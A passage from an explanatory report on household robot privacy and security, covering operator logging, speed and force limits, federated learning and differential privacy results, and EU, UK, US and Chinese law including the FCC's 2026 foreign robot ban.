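Approval can't stop an approved operator from photographing the screen, and the iRobot leak began with screenshots. Logs make such abuse easier to trace. A useful log records who connected, when, for what task and which rooms the robot entered, and operators can't edit it. Somebody also has to read it, or the company depends on a colleague noticing the abuse, as Ring did. A program could at least flag sessions that run long or happen without a booking.

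Logs are also sensitive, because a year of them shows a household's habits. The maker could keep the times and names longer than the video. No one has published an independent test of approval or logging on a household humanoid, so the evidence for these safeguards comes from failures at companies that lacked them.

### Limits on speed and force

An intruder or a model error may send a humanoid dangerous commands, so the last safeguard belongs between the robot's main computer and its motors. A small separate controller there can block any command that exceeds a fixed speed or force. If the manufacturer sets the limits and no remote message can change them, they hold even when an intruder controls everything else. Factories already use robot arms with such limits so that people can work beside them.

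Slowing a robot down sharply reduces its kinetic energy, which is ½*mv*². A 35-kilogram robot walking at 1 metre a second carries 17.5 joules, and at a quarter of that speed about 1.1 joules. But the slower robot takes four times as long to cross a room, and a robot with limited force can't lift a full laundry basket or open a sticking door.

Speed limits do not prevent falls, and a robot of this size releases about 200 joules when it falls. Cutting power to a two-legged robot can make it fall, so an emergency stop has to lower the body in a controlled way. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warned that a nearby attacker could turn off the window cleaner's suction motors while the robot clung to the glass. The controller should refuse that command from anyone until the robot is safely down. Force limits also cannot stop a robot from turning on a stove, which takes little force.

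In *Modality-Decoupled Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Embodied Intelligence in 6G*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that servers could enforce limits on movement and force in fleets of robots that learn together. These limits would catch a faulty model but would not protect against someone who has broken into the server.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets a robot maker train a model on recordings from homes without collecting them. Each robot receives the current model, trains it on its own recordings, and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A server averages the changes from all the homes and sends out the improved model, repeating the process for many rounds.

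The evidence on how well federated training works for robots is mixed. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary training on pooled data, first on LIBERO's simulated chores and then on real robot arms, where each site recorded its own tasks.

| Test | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 97.0% | 97.5% |
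| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 96.8% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA, simulated | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| π0.5, real arms at two sites | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| π0.5, real arms at three sites | 67.8% | 43.3% |

In simulation, the models with the most earlier training lost little or nothing, probably because they needed only small changes. The real robot arms were all the same type, but their owners had calibrated them differently, and at two of the sites the recorded wrist angles did not overlap. The averaged model usually reached for the right cube but then failed to grip or stack it properly. Homes would probably differ at least as much as laboratories do.

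In *RoboFL*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. Their federated method succeeded in 59.2% of trials on a real arm, against 46.9% for a model trained on pooled data. They divided six tasks among four clients and the server, apparently all on one arm, so the calibration problem would not have arisen. The server also refined the model on its own data. They claim no formal privacy guarantee.

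Sending all of π0.5 would take 7.24 GB per round, or about 48 minutes on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, which adds up to 80 hours over 100 rounds. A compact version of the update needed only 0.24 GB and reached the same success rate in simulation. Training also requires a powerful enough computer, either in the robot or elsewhere in the house.

With federated learning, robots send the company model updates instead of raw recordings, which keeps the recordings away from annotators, a later buyer of the company and police requests to it. Attackers can still reconstruct scenes from a robot's updates. Secure aggregation reduces this risk. Each pair of robots agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel in the total, so the server receives only the sum of the updates. The finished model can still reveal who took part,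 and a hijacked robot sending false updates is harder to detect because the server can't inspect updates individually.

Gong and colleagues found that privacy protections for robots that run on large models are sparse and fragmented, and most rely on federated learning or keys.

### Differential privacy

*Empirical Privacy Variance (2025)* gives the standard definition of differential privacy, which limits any one contributor's effect on the finished model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in one contributor, and let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

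Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A small ε means that the results look nearly the same with or without the contributor, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To see what this does to membership inference, let *S* be all the models that would make a tester say "this family took part". If the family did take part, the probability on the left is the rate of correct flags. If it did not, the probability on the right is the rate of false flags. So

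rate of correct flags ≤ e^ε × rate of false flags + δ.

With δ near zero and a false-flag rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 caps the correct-flag rate at 0.27%, which is e (about 2.72) times the false-flag rate. At the same false-flag rate, Peng and colleagues' tests on an undefended OpenVLA had correct-flag rates of 53% to 64%, depending on the part of the benchmark. With ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no limit, and a companion inequality for missed families lowers that only to 99.97%.

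The last column of this table applies the cap to the earlier example, in which 1,000 of 100,000 households took part.

| ε | Most that any test could catch, at 0.1% false flags | Chance that a flagged household took part, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 91% |

With differential privacy at ε = 1, an attack that flags a household as part of the training data can raise the probability that it took part from 1% to at most 2.7%. This limit holds for every possible attack, including those not yet invented, and no other safeguard for trained models offers such a guarantee. Real attacks usually fall short of the limit, so ε = 8 may still help in practice, but its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful.

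The usual way to train a model with differential privacy adds two steps, which *PrivORL (2025)* describes. The program clips each example's effect on the model, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed size *C*, and then adds random noise in proportion to *C*. *PrivORL* uses differential privacy to produce synthetic data for robots and other agents that learn from recorded behaviour, so that a company could share the synthetic data instead of the recordings. Outside robotics, Google has trained a language model called VaultGemma this way, and Meta has used the method in its services, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD (2026)*.

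The guarantee covers whatever the company counts as one contributor, and this choice can make it useless. If the company sets ε = 1 for each image, the guarantee for a whole household weakens at least in proportion to the number of images from that home. Eight images bring the household to ε = 8, and NEO's cameras take that many in less than a tenth of a second. Neighbouring frames are also almost identical, so hiding the influence of one frame does not protect a kitchen that also appears in the next.

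Differential privacy has to protect the household as a unit, including all the data it ever contributed. This is simple in federated learning because each home sends one update per round. The server or the robot can clip the whole update to size *C*, and the new model is the old one plus (sum of clipped updates + noise) / *K*, where *K* is the number of homes. A cleaner who works in five homes, each protected at ε = 1, is protected only at ε = 5. At that level, a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate could detect the cleaner's data up to 15% of the time.

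Liu and colleagues provide the clearest published figures for robot models. They simulated 16 sites with four kinds of robot arm, each with 500 demonstrations. Their federated method succeeded in 84.8% of trials without privacy noise and 72.7% at ε = 0.5. Spreading the protection evenly over the model cut success to 35.6%. The same amount of noise lowered success by 1.1 percentage points when added to the part of the model that handles language, 9.6 in vision and 16 in movement, so the best arrangement put most of the noise into language.

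The privacy guarantee covered each demonstration separately. Fourteen demonstrations from the same home would raise its ε to 7, at which the guarantee no longer limits how often a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate could correctly detect that home's data. A site that contributed the full 500 demonstrations had no meaningful protection. Protecting whole households would have required far more noise, because it would have meant hiding one contributor in 16 instead of one demonstration in 8,000.

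A large fleet would do better because the noise in the average shrinks as *K* grows. For the same *C*, the noise would be 625 times smaller with 10,000 homes than with 16. A maker with that many robots in use could perhaps protect whole households at a tolerable loss, while one with 100 customers probably could not. Nobody has published such a test with robots in real homes.

### Measures for each adversary

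A maker with a small budget should begin with the server checks, separate credentials and signed updates, which protect every home with one of its robots without limiting what the robots can do. The table lists the measures that would help most against each adversary.

| Adversary | Measures to put first | Sold or in use today | Only in research so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant criminals | Access checks, separate credentials, compulsory second login step | All three, though some makers omit them | Cameras that change their scrambling for every frame |
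| People within radio range | A separate pairing secret for each robot, signed updates, a promised support period | All three, though makers rarely say how long support will last | Nothing essential |
| Staff and contractors | Approval that the robot enforces, logs, masking before video leaves the robot | 1X advertises approval and masking for NEO | Masking with a calculated guarantee |
| The company or a later buyer | Processing on the robot, early deletion | On-robot processing, to varying degrees | Federated training of robot models, with differential privacy for whole households |
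| Governments | End-to-end encryption, less stored data | Ring offers the encryption for its cameras | Cameras that discard private detail before capture |
| An abusive partner | Lens cover, microphone switch, light that software can't turn off | Covers and microphone switches on some cameras and speakers | Nothing essential |
| An employer of domestic workers | The same covers and lights, no-go areas, deletion when the job ends | No-go areas, which the employer controls | Nothing essential |
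| Anyone who takes over a humanoid | Fixed limits on speed and force | Factory arms that work beside people | Safe limits for a two-legged robot that may fall |

Owners can also close the bedroom door while a vacuum runs, park a humanoid facing a wall, and erase a robot's data and remove it from their account before selling it, all at no cost. These steps don't protect a cleaner or partner whom the owner wants to watch. To protect them, the maker has to build the cover and the light into every robot it sells.

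## What does the law require, and has it been enforced?

Until recently, few laws required robot makers to include safeguards, so they could leave most of them out. The European Union and the United Kingdom now have binding security rules for connected products. The United States relies on privacy cases, a voluntary label and, since July 2026, a ban on most new foreign-made models.

### Must the robot be secure?

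Under EU law, any robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is radio equipment. Since 1 August 2025, makers of internet-connected radio equipment have had to protect networks and personal data, and guard against fraud if the device handles payments. These rules apply to the device itself, so they would have done little about the faults in DJI's and Shark's servers. The rules end on 11 December 2027, according to CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339*. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies in full from that day, and according to Product Compliance Institute's *Cybersecurity* (2025), the act's requirements include everything in the radio rules.

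The CRA also covers remote processing that the maker provides and the product needs, so it applies to a fleet's servers. A maker may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. The maker must control access, collect only the data that the product needs, and give owners an easy way to erase their data. It must also fix flaws for a stated support period, normally at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with iRobot's 2022 revenue of $1.2 billion, 2.5% would be $30 million.

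Most of these duties do not apply yet, but the reporting duties do. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The maker must send a final report within 14 days of a fix. It must also inform affected users.

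The reporting duty covers products of any age, even those the maker no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). But it applies only if someone has exploited the flaw. DJI found no evidence that its Romo vacuums were misused, and there is no public evidence that Shark's were. If neither was misused, neither fault would have triggered a report. In the Ecovacs attacks, the company would have had to report the PIN flaw if it helped the intruders, but might not have had to if they needed only reused passwords.

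The EU has not postponed either date. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* still gives 11 December 2027 for full application. However, a July 2026 draft would delay by two months this year's deadlines for writing the technical standards that will tell makers how to comply, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). That would leave makers less time to apply the standards. Individual robots already on the market by December 2027 are generally exempt from the other duties unless the maker substantially modifies them later, so many homes will keep vacuums that never had to meet those requirements.

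The UK's connected-product law, in force since 29 April 2024, is much narrower. A maker may not use default passwords that are the same on every unit or easy to guess. It also has to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long security updates will last. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

While the law was still a bill, Which? argued for it by citing the Enabot Ebo Air, a camera robot that had the same default password on every unit. The law now bans shared default passwords. Which? also asked for a minimum support period, rules for online marketplaces and a right to a refund for insecure products. Parliament did not set a minimum period, so a maker can comply by promising six months of updates, as long as it tells buyers.

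No US federal law sets a general security standard for consumer robots, but California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that use radio, created a voluntary label called the US Cyber Trust Mark. In 2025 the FCC investigated the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen to run the programme, and UL Solutions withdrew that December. The label had not yet reached shops.

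In 2025, China published a national standard for the information security of service robots. It is a recommended standard, so companies adopt it voluntarily unless a law or contract refers to it.

| Rules | Binding? | State in December 2026 | Would they cover a server fault like DJI's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU radio equipment rules | Yes | In force until 11 December 2027 | Doubtful, since they apply to the device |
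| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Reporting in force; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Yes, for every robot placed on the market from that date, even if the model is older |
| UK connected-product law | Yes | In force | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | No | Lead administrator withdrew in December 2025 | Only for makers that join |
| China's service-robot standard | No | Published | Only for makers that adopt it |

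### May the company collect and train on recordings?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. A robot maker can rely on its contract with the owner for what the robot needs to do, such as sending video to the owner's phone. For other purposes, it may rely on consent, which must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. It can also claim a "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent, but it must then show that it needs the data and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

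A contract to clean someone's floor is unlikely to justify using their data to train the next model, because training is a different purpose. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a legitimate interest can justify training, depending partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used that way. Few people expect this of a robot vacuum in their bathroom, so consent is the safer basis for a robot maker. The company may need explicit consent for images that reveal someone's health, such as one of a hospital bed in the living room.

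The buyer's consent does not cover anyone else in the home. The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household activities, so an owner who checks the kitchen through a robot usually needs no legal basis. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a home security camera that also filmed the street fell outside the exemption. Filming a nanny to supervise her may also fall outside it, because the owner is then acting as an employer.

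The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for household processing. A maker that stores, labels or trains on recordings is still bound by the GDPR, whatever the owner does with them. A guest can therefore have stronger rights against the maker than against the host. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about ticket inspectors' body cameras in Stockholm, that a company must inform people when it films them. A robot that sends a guest's image to its maker raises a similar problem, and a notice in the owner's app doesn't reach the guest.

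Some makers seem to fall short of much simpler requirements. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported GDPR failures in two of the three consumer robots they tested, including sending data without documented consent, giving people no way to exercise their rights, and moving data across borders without an identified legal basis. These findings rest on the researchers' reading of the law, and no regulator has confirmed them.

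The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have passed their own. These laws typically let residents see and delete their data and refuse its sale, and many require consent for sensitive data such as health information. They give residents much less protection against companies using their data to train AI, because a company can often collect ordinary recordings until somebody objects. Residents usually can't sue under these laws and have to rely on the state's attorney general to enforce them.

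Illinois has a much stronger law for biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a written release before it collects a face scan or voiceprint. Anyone affected can sue, whether or not they own the device, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally. If a company's robots scanned the faces of five guests in each of 10,000 Illinois homes without a release, the company could owe $50 million even at the lower rate. The law does not cover ordinary photographs, so it would not stop the company from storing video of the same guests.

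Children have separate protection. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's consent for children under 16, though each country can lower the age to 13. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires parental consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. Stricter COPPA rules, which companies have had to follow since April 2026, prohibit keeping children's data indefinitely and generally require separate parental consent to disclose it to another company for training AI.

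COPPA applies to companies whose services are aimed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. It clearly covers a talking toy, but it might not cover a general household robot that records the same child. It is harder for a company to claim that it did not know it was recording children if its robot stores profiles listing users' ages, as Energize Lab's did.

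### What happened when companies broke the rules?

The closest cases come from the FTC. In May 2023, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million over employees spying on customers and hackers breaking into their accounts. The FTC later sent more than $5.6 million in refunds to about 117,000 customers, or roughly $48 each.

The other terms will probably matter more. Ring, which denied breaking the law, had to limit who could watch customers' videos and require a second login step for customers and staff. It also had to delete videos and face data obtained before 2018, along with the models and algorithms derived from them. This requirement did not cover anything Ring had built from later recordings.

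On the same day, the FTC and the Justice Department announced a $25 million penalty against Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant. They alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to delete inactive child accounts and some recordings. It is also barred from improving its products with recordings that customers have asked it to delete. The penalty equals about 23 minutes of Amazon's 2023 revenue, so the limits on using recordings for training are the more serious consequence.

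The only one of these cases that involved a robot concerned location data, not cameras or microphones. Apitor, a Chinese company, sells programmable toy robots for children aged 6 to 14. In September 2025 the US government alleged that Apitor's Android app had let another Chinese company's software collect children's precise locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay. Apitor also had to delete the data unless parents consented, and make sure that outside software in its app follows the children's privacy rules.

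In 2017 Germany's telecoms regulator banned the talking doll My Friend Cayla as an illegal hidden listening device and told parents to destroy it. German law forbids devices that look like ordinary objects and can secretly record or transmit speech. That law would be hard to apply to a robot vacuum with a visible camera, but it could apply to AI toys.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined or sued Ecovacs, DJI, Shark's maker, Unitree or Energize Lab over the robot incidents of 2024 to 2026. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA published warnings about Ecovacs robots, and the South Korean agencies had the makers of vacuums that failed their tests correct the faults. Investigations may also be under way in private. Ireland's data protection regulator took almost four years to decide a case about TikTok, so it is too early to tell whether regulators will act on a flaw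 from 2026.

### Who may sell a robot?

The most far-reaching US measure restricts robots based on where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Makers need the FCC's authorisation to sell most electronics in the United States, and new models of listed equipment can't get it. The FCC (2026) stressed that owners can keep their robots and that shops can keep selling models it has already authorised. Schenck (2026), in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*, pointed out that the authorised models include some with clear security risks.

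The FCC's definition of advanced robotic devices covers far more than humanoids. According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), it includes ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including their dock, operate at a distance from a person, and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software. Most robot vacuums fit that description, but a lighter tabletop companion robot does not, even if it records a family's conversations all day.

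Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot avoids the FCC's ban if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A vacuum with $200 of parts would need more than $130 of American ones. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. The owner's nationality doesn't determine whether a robot counts as foreign, as The Gadgeteer's *Why the FCC could make your next robot vacuum harder to buy* (2026) notes in the case of iRobot, which Picea now owns.

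The Department of War can exempt particular robots. Applicants have until 1 January 2028 and must submit plans for hiring, factory space and investment in the United States. The first exemptions for robots, in the FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), went to four models from the Swedish company Husqvarna in September. Schock's *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (2026) reports that 13 makers had exemptions by 30 October and that only one, the Californian start-up Matic, makes robot vacuums. Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, iRobot and Shark were not among the 13, and it is not publicly known whether they had applied. The count comes from a German smart-home site that relied on other reports.

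The government justifies the ban by the risks of surveillance, remote takeover and dependence on foreign supply. In its *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the FCC warned that hostile actors could use robots' data to watch Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". Sidley adds that the evidence included a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots, a description that fits DJI's Romo. The incident therefore led to some official action, though not against the company for the flaw. Supporters also fear dependence on China, which has roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids, according to Chan's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

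Robbins (2026), testifying to Congress for the robotics trade group AUVSI six days before the ban, argued that doing nothing would cost far more than acting. Robbins wanted restrictions alongside public investment, and AUVSI's members include companies that would gain from both. Robbins also supported the GUARD Act, which would require security agencies to review humanoids and robot dogs from China and some other countries, according to the Washington Times (2026). A different bill with the same short name would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, and the House passed it as part of a defence bill in July, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

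Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the ban protectionism that would only hurt American companies and consumers, Quartz (2026) reported. A Morningstar analyst quoted by Chan said the ban shields American developers from price competition but will not materially slow China's progress in humanoid robots.

For households, the bigger weakness is that the ban depends on where a robot was made, not how secure it is. An American-made vacuum with a fault like the Romo's could still get authorisation. Samsung and LG, whose vacuums did best overall in the South Korean security tests, would need an exemption for new models they make abroad, just as Ecovacs would. The ban does address the risk of a government ordering a company to hand over data, which a security test can't, but that risk remains for every foreign-made robot already in American homes.

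The ban could also have made those robots less safe. FCC rules generally bar makers from modifying listed equipment, and Sidley notes that without a waiver they couldn't have issued even a minor security patch. The FCC issued a waiver on the same day, which allows software updates that protect consumers to continue until at least 1 January 2029. A vacuum bought in 2026 may well still be in use then, and whether it can receive a patch will depend on the FCC extending the waiver.

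The EU has no comparable ban, and Schock reports that Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs continue to sell in Germany.

### Guests, distant operators, company sales and trained models

Guests can rarely use the rights they have. Under the GDPR, a cleaner can ask a robot's maker for recordings of herself, but she first has to know which company made it. The company may reply that it can't tell which person in its videos she is, and she might have to send a photograph of her face to prove it. In most American states she would have no comparable right to sue. When a host spies on a guest through a robot, the case usually falls under criminal law, as it did for the husband in Taiwan.

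How EU law treats operators abroad depends on how the company is organised. The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, partly because staff in China could remotely access Europeans' data without adequate protection, so viewing data from another country can count as exporting it. But under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, it is not an export when people send their own data directly to a foreign company. A robot that streams video from a German kitchen straight to its maker in California might therefore fall outside the export rules. The rest of the GDPR would still apply if the maker sells to Europeans, though a German regulator would have difficulty inspecting an operator's room in California.

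When a company changes hands, its customers' data usually goes with it. A US bankruptcy court must appoint an independent ombudsman if a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy. That safeguard does not cover a sale of shares like iRobot's, in which the same company keeps the data. A European buyer must follow the GDPR's limits on how it uses recordings, but customers have no say in who buys the company.

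The law is least settled on models that companies have already trained. In a 2024 opinion, the EU authorities said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a company to retrain or erase one in serious cases. In practice, a family would have to persuade a regulator that the model still contains something about their home, and the best available tests can't reliably prove that. The FTC avoided this problem in the Ring case by ordering the company to delete whatever it had built from the videos, without examining what the models retained. No regulator appears to have ordered a robot maker to do the same.
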